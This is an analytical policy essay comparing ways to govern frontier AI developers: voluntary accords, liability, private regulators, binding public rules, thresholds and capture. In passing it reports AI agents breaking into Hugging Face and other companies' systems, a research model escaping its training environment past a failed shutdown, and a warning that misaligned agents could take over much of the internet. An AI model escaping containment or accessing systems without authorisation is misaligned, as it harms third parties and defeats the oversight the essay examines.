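A developer has trained the model, seen its test results and watched people use it, so it usually knows more about the model than any official does. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump made this point in September, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it hard to get into the models because they were "very complex". Thierer argues that no developer needs to be wise, because markets are a discovery process in which many firms try different products and safeguards, and customers gradually find out which ones work. If an official picks one approach for everybody, nobody learns whether another would have been better.

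Supporters also expect competition and concern for reputation to keep companies careful. A bank that reads about a model breaking into other companies' computers can buy from another developer, and a developer that foresees this will spend on safeguards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further at the White House in September, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

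Delaying a model's release can also do harm. If a model would help researchers find a treatment a month sooner, holding it back for a month will lead to the deaths of patients who needed that treatment, and newspapers will not report those deaths as the result of a regulator's decision. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. He proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, so that officials can prepare without delaying the release.

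Thierer worries most about the political power officials would gain from controlling AI. People use AI to write, search, study and argue, so an official with power over the models has some power over those activities. Thierer warns that once the government owns part of the industry, officials will choose which firms to support and which applications to allow. He applies this warning to both outright ownership and "soft" versions, such as the equity stakes that Trump administration officials have discussed with AI companies. Zuckerberg similarly wants a "balance of power that favors individuals".

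### The law that already applies

Companies that make their own decisions about frontier AI are still subject to the law. A person harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence, but must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. Negligence is part of tort law, the law of wrongful injury. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, AI policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) describes tort law as the current default mechanism for governing frontier AI in America and notes that it is mostly state law. Customers can also sue a company that breaks its contract with them, and older statutes on computer crime may cover what an AI agent does online.

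A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach is already testing how existing law applies to AI companies. The class action, in a San Francisco court, alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud statute and is responsible even though its models acted autonomously. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody yet knows which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

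Consumer protection law lets a public agency act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

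The FTC opened its current probe of Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its own records showed them failing, the FTC could call the advertising deceptive without needing a statute that mentions AI. It has not announced any such finding against either company.

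The probe is useful evidence for Thierer's side that general law can reach AI companies. It is a slightly awkward example, though, because Anthropic has warned that the investigation could force changes in how it designs its models, and a standard as loose as "unfair" gives the FTC plenty of discretion. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this standard. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. And a consumer protection law fits misleading advertising much better than it fits an attack on a stranger's network.

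### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies added promises to these legal duties. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia met Trump at the White House and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force.

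| Layer | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | In place by December 31, 2026 |
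| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. The accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to see them, and it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

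Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions open. An outside auditor with real access could catch a failure that staff had missed or explained away, and a director who had read the report could not later claim ignorance. But much depends on who the auditor is. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord never defines who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding laboratory for six months while another paid the consultants who had designed its controls to check a small part of them, and both would have kept their promise. The accord's text does leave this gap, though Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules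 on auditors.

The board committee has a similar weakness. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace a director who becomes too independent.

General law may give the promises more force than the accord does. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same argument against a company that publicly promised an independent audit and bought a sham one. The argument would work best against specific promises, so companies have a reason to keep theirs vague.

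Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. More pledges have followed. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

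### Competing private regulators

Ball offers the most developed version of this view. He thinks general law alone is not enough for frontier AI, but he does not want a single government regulator either. He worries about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them, and even more about lobbying by other groups. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and an agency with authority over every model would give them a single place to lobby for slowing it down. He also expects Congress to underfund a regulator, and points to the federal bureau that enforces chip export controls, which runs on outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support.

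Ball therefore asks why regulation should be a government monopoly at all, an idea he credits mainly to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's work on "regulatory markets". His proposal has five steps:

1. A legislature passes a law that lets the government authorise private governance bodies, as many as it sees fit.
2. Each body chooses its own technical standards and its own way of checking them, and the bodies compete with one another on cost and method.
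3. A developer decides whether to join and which body to join.
4. That body examines the developer and certifies that it meets a heightened standard of care. The examination can cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it only uses internally.
5. In return, the law protects the developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

Suppose criminals use a model to defraud 10,000 people in a day. If the developer has joined the scheme, the victims can sue only the criminals. Otherwise they can also sue the developer, and a jury may have to decide whether it did enough to prevent the fraud. Ball compares the developer to a phone company, which can't be sued when a swindler makes a call. He argues that negligence law works especially badly for AI because liability depends on which harms a company could reasonably have foreseen, and almost any human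 wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of a machine that can think. Courts are also an expensive way to help victims. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches them, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

Certification would not protect a developer from every lawsuit. Ball wrote in 2025 that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company could and probably should be liable. The Hugging Face breach, about fifteen months later, was an accident of that general kind, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from the class action. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge killings concern what a user did, so a certified developer might well have been immune from them. Immunity by itself would pay the families nothing, unlike the vaccine programme, which pays the people it stops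 from suing.

Letting developers choose their own regulator is risky because a regulator that wants more members can offer easier standards, and its rivals then have to match them or lose business. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose the agency that would give their mortgage securities the best credit rating.

Ball's scheme relies on government officials to prevent such a race by deciding which private bodies to authorise and then supervising them. If officials can also withdraw an authorisation, developers that relied on a lax body risk losing their protection from lawsuits, so those with a lot to lose should prefer a strict body. Supervising a few bodies is also easier than examining every model. But officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad standard, and enough nerve to act against a body that had certified the largest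 companies in the country.

Ball's private governance bodies would still be a much stronger check than the auditors in the September accord. Those auditors report to the company's directors, who can ignore their findings. Ball's bodies would also answer to the government, and a developer that failed their examination would lose something valuable.

### How well the premises hold

The claim about knowledge is true, but a company can fail to act on a danger its staff know about. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, and that those concerns went unheeded while executives pressed for faster testing. Zuckerberg also unintentionally weakens the claim in his essay, because if companies can lend the government their engineers and half-trained models, officials can acquire much of the knowledge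 that supposedly only developers have.

Competition rewards companies for what customers can see and care about. Customers want a model that works and keeps their own data safe, but they may not mind much if it endangers strangers. Competition also penalises companies that slow down. An essay in Fortune (2026) calls restraint by a single company "a strategic liability", and Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Two months later investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They may have judged the incidents minor, or been reassured that Anthropic reported them, but there is little sign that the incidents did the company much harm.

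Some of the companies no longer believe in market discipline. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) describes the AI race as "being run without rules" and asks for mandatory government testing. Defenders of the market can answer that large companies often like rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This may partly explain Microsoft's position, although Ball, who shares many of these defenders' views, finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers.

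Zuckerberg's argument about delay is strongest for a model with large benefits and small risks. It is weaker as a claim about the national lead, because delaying a model's release is different from delaying development. A review that held back every release by a month would keep the public a month behind where it could have been, but that gap would not grow unless the review also delayed work on the next model. The government could use the model in the meantime. Anthropic held back Mythos, for example, and China's Kimi K3 still did not overtake it at attacking networks. This is only one case, and a month would matter more if the lead shrank to a few weeks.

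Recent events add support to the worry about political control. The June export order took two Claude models away from everyone, including people the government had no wish to stop. But Thierer argues mainly against state ownership and central planning. His argument is much weaker against a narrow rule, such as a requirement to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because that rule gives officials little say over what people write or read.

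Praising existing law is also in some tension with asking for relief from it. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have sought immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal override of state laws. The override matters most here because tort law is mostly state law, so a broadly written federal statute could abolish the lawsuits that are supposed to keep companies careful. Congress could avoid this by overriding only the states' AI-specific rules and leaving ordinary negligence claims alone, which anyone who says that general law is enough should be able to accept.

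### Harms too large to pay for

Liability makes a company careful by making it pay for the damage it does. But a company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a disaster has probability p and does harm H, the expected harm to the public is p × H. If the company is worth W, and W is less than H, its owners expect to lose at most p × W. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

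Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and its next model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $50 million because they can lose no more than the company is worth. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth its cost to the public but not to the owners. Concern for reputation is limited in the same way, because a bankrupt company has no future customers to lose.

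The largest developers have a lot to lose from a disaster. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic equals the value of preventing about 115,000 deaths, and most accidents would be far smaller. However, Anthropic could not pay claims up to its full valuation, because it has been making operating losses and a disaster that led to enormous claims would also destroy most of the company's value. The worst cases that the companies warn about, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill millions. Liability would stop deterring a small developer at much lower levels of damage, and the same is true of a foreign developer that has published its weights and that American courts can hardly reach.

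One argument for company control is that small accidents usually come before large ones, and companies do bear the consequences of the small ones. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody died. The argument is good if the same safeguards prevent both small and large accidents, but a company could become very good at containing its agents and still release a model that provides instructions for growing a virus.

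Insurance is another possibility, since an insurer that has to cover the damage will insist on precautions. But insurers also have limited capital, and they avoid risks they can't price. Ball recounts how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others.

Executives and their families would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe, which should frighten them more than any lawsuit. That fear restrains executives who believe that stopping would prevent the disaster, but it has much less effect on those who expect a rival to build the same thing a few months later.

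Ball accepts that punishing misuse afterwards is not enough, and that developers must bear at least some of the cost of the harm their systems make possible. The private bodies he proposes would examine a company before anything went wrong, which is the right time to deal with a harm that nobody could pay for. But joining is voluntary, and the reward is protection from lawsuits, which is worth least to a company that could never have paid the damages.

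## The case for binding public rules on private developers

Supporters of binding rules want limits that apply to every large developer, whereas Ball would let each developer decide whether to join a regulator. Private companies would still build frontier models, but a public authority would set conditions and could punish companies that broke them. Amodei has become the best-known advocate of this view, although his own company would have to obey the rules.

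In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why he had previously asked only for transparency. Regulators face the "Collingridge dilemma", in which they know too little about a new technology to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their tests and report incidents, to build up evidence. Amodei thinks Mythos ended that period by showing that a model could threaten banks and infrastructure. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. But AI testing is less developed than this comparison suggests. Aviation regulators have decades of crash records and well-understood tests for engines and wings, whereas Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent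 AI evaluation does not exist yet.

The case for a binding rule holds even if companies are careful. Take the two laboratories that both race although they would rather both pause. Suppose racing against a rival that pauses is worth 4 to a laboratory, a joint pause 3, a joint race 2 and a lone pause 1. A regulator then fines each laboratory F for racing. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 4 − F and pausing 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 − F and pausing 1. When F is greater than 1, pausing is better in both cases, so neither laboratory has to trust the other. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, F has to be greater than 2. It is therefore consistent for a company to ask for a binding rule that it would refuse to follow alone.

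OpenAI agrees in principle and says decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab". Outside the industry, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that only quick action by Congress can restore public trust in AI, and that civil society and the people AI affects should have a say in the rules.

### Who tests and who can say no

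Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's June essay, would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreements.

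Anthropic is less definite about who could stop a release. Amodei's essay calls for a government power to block or reverse one, but in the framework the company presents this as one of several options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with something lighter. Under the option it describes, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
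- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found that a model in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. An optional safeguard against overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. With that safeguard, the agency could do little about a lenient evaluation unless it showed that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed.

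OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means Congress could make the requirement meaningless by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet. OpenAI partly concedes this, since it wants Congress to build up CAISI before giving it major new duties.

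Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It is based partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, funded by the brokers it regulates, that writes and enforces binding rules under the SEC's supervision. FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check compliance with the framework once a year, let the company respond before they finished their report, and send it to FARO in confidence. At first they would examine only procedure, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in a summary of the plan, so it is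 unclear how binding they would be.

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider what should make a law apply in the first place. They would regulate the company instead of the model, much as American law does with banks and insurers. The law would apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They leave open what the law would require, so lawmakers could combine this trigger with any of the other designs.

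At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond Amodei's June position and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), testers could block training inside a company as well as releases, and developers could not pass certain levels of capability unless safety improved to match.

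The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these designs that is already law.

| Design | Whom it binds | Who tests | Who can block a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Developers above a compute figure and a revenue or spending figure | Developer and independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | Fines that rise with global revenue; release bans |
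| Amodei, November | Companies at or near the frontier | Government or licensed third parties | The testing authority, which could also block internal training | No figure |
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI and certified assessors | Only the developer | "Enforceable consequences", no figure |
| Google | Developers of frontier models | Developer; auditors check procedure | No clear power to block | No figure |
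| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Companies above a spending figure | Open | Open | Open |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Developer; the European Commission can run its own evaluation | No approval in advance; the Commission can restrict a model on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint went further than most of the 2026 plans. Pielemeier and colleagues note that it called for licences both to deploy a powerful model and to run the data centres that train one. Under a licence, the developer has to wait for permission, whereas under most of the 2026 plans the developer can proceed unless the authority finds a reason to object.

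The American plans also differ on state law. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals, and says compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants any override to be narrow. If Congress overrode state law first and built the federal agency later, developers would face fewer rules in the meantime than they do now.

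### The European law in use

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the summer's incidents had given the Commission its first occasion to use these powers. The AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face and three other companies. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open within the month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision may slip to January. *EU 'currently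 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, as of December 6, the Commission was still studying the companies' answers to its questions.

The Commission could lose on the preliminary question of whether the Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. On a broad reading of the exemption, the Act would not cover one of the most serious losses of control so far. The Commission has a good reply, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

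The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness, because lawmakers defined a serious incident for AI systems (finished products) but also applied the duty to the underlying models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that a purely literal reading could defeat the duty's purpose, and that courts should interpret the wording in light of the law's aims. No court has yet ruled on either question.

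Even a successful case might not cost a developer much. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months is equivalent to about $44 billion a year, and a fine of 3 percent would be $1.3 billion. That is large by ordinary standards but less than a tenth of one percent of the company's valuation. A fine deters only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule, and a few weeks' lead over rivals could easily be worth more than $1.3 billion to a frontier developer. Losing access to the European market would hurt far more, so the Commission's power to restrict a model is probably the stronger threat.

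### Where the rules begin to apply

Every one of these plans needs a threshold, or it would cover students and small businesses along with OpenAI. The most common kind counts the arithmetic operations used in training, called floating-point operations or FLOP. For a standard language model, a rough formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Anthropic's framework also uses 10²⁵ as one of its tests, and Google would start with 10²⁶.

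These thresholds no longer mark the frontier. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, one chip would take about 290,000 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If they could all work on a single run, they would pass the threshold in about six hours.

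Ball and Ramakrishnan think the deeper problem is that training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also improve when they get more time to think, which uses compute that a training threshold doesn't count.

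What counts toward the threshold is open to dispute. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count that work. The regulator would also have to decide how to count a training run that fails and starts again. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept a model just under the threshold.

Revenue and spending are relatively easy to measure, so rules can use them to determine which developers are covered. Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but earned $50 million would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. A laboratory that trained the same model and spent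 $2 billion on research would be covered even if it had no product.

A spending test misses dangerous models that are cheap to build. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network. Google and Anthropic expect to move towards thresholds based on what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to recognise them, and that one purpose of regulation is to find this out.

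### The figure of 50 casualties

Some critics of Anthropic's proposal cite a third kind of threshold, a harm of 50 casualties, which comes from California's SB 53 and does not appear in the framework itself. Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends following the definition in SB 53. That definition covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

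Anthropic's rules would apply even if nobody had died. Compute and money determine which developers must test and report, while the definition of harm sets how bad a possible outcome must be to count as catastrophic. If an evaluator found a significant risk that a model would help someone kill 60 people, the agency could seek a ban under the option described above before anyone had misused the model.

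Anthropic's rule on incident reporting has the same gap as California's, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other incidents that developers would have to report, within 15 days, are stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the Hugging Face breach only if its models had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A rule requiring developers to report any case where a model enters someone else's computers without permission would have covered the breach, whether or not anyone was hurt.

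The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, relies on the number more directly. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's emergency powers and its auditing standard both concern risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The post welcomes the bill but suggests that its drafters set the numbers as low as they thought they could get away with.

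### Models that stay inside the company

Testing before release does not cover models that a company never releases. The OpenAI research model that escaped its training environment in September was not available to customers. Developers also use their newest models to write code and run experiments, sometimes for months before releasing them, and anyone who stole the weights during that time could use the models too.

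The June plans only partly address this. Anthropic would have developers include substantially riskier internal models in their six-monthly reports, but a company can build and use a new model between two reports. OpenAI's blueprint limits the mandatory CAISI evaluation to models headed for public release, though certified assessors would periodically review "highly capable internal deployments". Google's attestation also comes just before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach fits the problem better, because a law covering the whole company can apply to its security, its secret algorithms and the way its staff use unreleased models.

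Amodei changed his emphasis after the Hugging Face breach. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents might take over much of the internet. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. His November plan would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

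An assessment at the start of training has no model to test yet, so it has to examine how the developer plans to isolate the model, who will monitor it and what would make them stop training. Such an assessment might have exposed the flaw in the automatic shutdown that failed during OpenAI's September escape. It could not have shown how the finished model would behave, so the second assessment, before internal use, is also important.

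The speed limit in Amodei's plan is aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a better one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). If a laboratory finished a stronger model every four months (an invented interval), the 14-day wait would cover about 12 percent of the time between models, and the proposed legal wait would cover 50 to 75 percent. The difference shows how much longer Amodei would have Anthropic wait if its rivals had to do the same.

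The limit would be hard to enforce. Anthropic lets its safety and security staff use a new model immediately, but research that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more capable. An outside regulator reading documents could hardly tell which of the two an experiment was meant to do. An evaluator working alongside the researchers would have a better chance, provided the company could not remove an evaluator who objected.

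### Regulatory capture

Much of the opposition to these plans concerns the companies that wrote them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. The objection is that large developers ask for rules because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot.

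Binding rules could plausibly favor large developers. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year (an invented figure) whatever a developer's size, that would be about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue but 20 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $100 million. If the rule drove a few such developers out of business, Anthropic might gain more than it paid. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, among the competitors pushing back, in its case with a post about who gets to define the rules. The biggest companies were more supportive of Amodei's September proposals. Parekh recalls that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed them within hours, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

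Anthropic's answer is to exempt small developers. Its framework would not apply to the $100 million developer in the example unless the developer spent more than $1 billion on research. The exemption has grown since 2025, when Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, a fifth of the present figure. In the example, a company just over the present threshold would pay 4 percent of its revenue, which would be a burden but would probably not put it out of business.

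Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. They could be right, because a bank might demand the same audit from every supplier, including exempt ones, and a startup that hopes to grow has to prepare before it reaches the threshold. But these costs are much smaller than the cost of complying from the first day. The exemption therefore answers most of Sacks's objection, as long as Congress keeps it in the final law and raises the threshold with inflation.

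Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the rules would be too easy on the largest companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei would make every developer adopt practices Anthropic already follows and leave the industry to police itself. Exempting small firms would not address this objection.

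Karpf focuses on the evaluators who would work inside the laboratories. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work beside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may avoid offending a future employer. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approving the books of Enron, a lucrative client, before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He would rather see the FTC enforce existing law more aggressively.

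Anthropic's framework has some protection against lenient evaluators. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer, and might have to wait before taking a job there. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no single company controlled their income. Government agencies could also rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Random assignment would stop developers from giving more work to lenient evaluators, and agencies could stop assigning evaluators whose reasoning was sloppy.

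Most of these protections are suggestions. Anthropic writes that agencies "could" assign evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A legislature might enact the duty to hire an evaluator but drop the rest. Random assignment also works poorly in a small field, because if most qualified evaluators share friends, funders and former employers with the laboratories, a random draw will usually pick someone with those ties.

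Karpf's criticism applies more strongly to Google's plan than to Anthropic's, since the industry would pay for FARO, hold seats on its board and receive its audits in private. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* adds that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem by reserving special oversight for national security dangers and leaving most other harms to existing law.

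Recent legislation gives Karpf some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that new laws increasingly hold companies to safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Lobbying could explain this pattern, but lawmakers may also be cautious and prefer to require what at least one company has already shown to be possible.

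Anthropic's proposals also include measures that a company interested only in shutting out rivals would leave out, such as bans on its own releases, fines that grow with its revenue and no immunity from lawsuits. Investors did not seem worried, and the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of Amodei's November essay. Investors may have doubted that Congress would act, or been reassured that the rules would bind competitors too.

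Lawmakers could meet much of Karpf's objection by changing who does the testing at the start. Anthropic would begin with private evaluators and let a government agency take over some or all of their work later. ARI would have the government test first and hand the work to approved private firms only once a healthy market for them existed. ARI's order avoids relying on evaluators whose independence nobody has yet tested, but it requires Congress to pay for enough government experts before the law takes effect.

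## The case for spreading control more widely

The plans for binding rules would leave frontier models with the same few companies, and some economists and advocates of open AI think this concentration of power is the main problem. Depending on a company makes it harder to regulate. If thirty firms supplied the models that hospitals, banks and ministries run on, banning one would be an inconvenience, but with only three suppliers, a ban would hurt many people who did nothing wrong, as the June order against Anthropic's models did in allied countries.

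Wealth also buys political influence. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a dominant firm is better able to win political influence and has more reason to want it, and that this influence then helps it stay dominant. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) extend the argument to a future in which AI does any cognitive work that people can do. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and whoever controlled the leading systems would hold power "far beyond traditional economic domains". They admit this is speculative but want competition policy to guard against it now.

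### Why a few companies pull ahead

Developing a model costs a great deal, adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and serving one more customer costs very little. If development costs F a year, serving one user costs c, and the company has q users, then:

average cost per user = F ÷ q + c

Suppose two companies sell equally good models. In this invented example, each spends $2 billion a year on development and $20 a year on serving each user, but one has 200 million users and the other has 20 million. The larger company's average cost is $10 + $20 = $30 per user, and the smaller company's is $100 + $20 = $120. If both charge $40, the larger one makes $2 billion a year, which it can put into its next model, and the smaller one loses $1.6 billion. The smaller company can't cover its costs by raising its price, because its customers would switch to the equally good $40 model.

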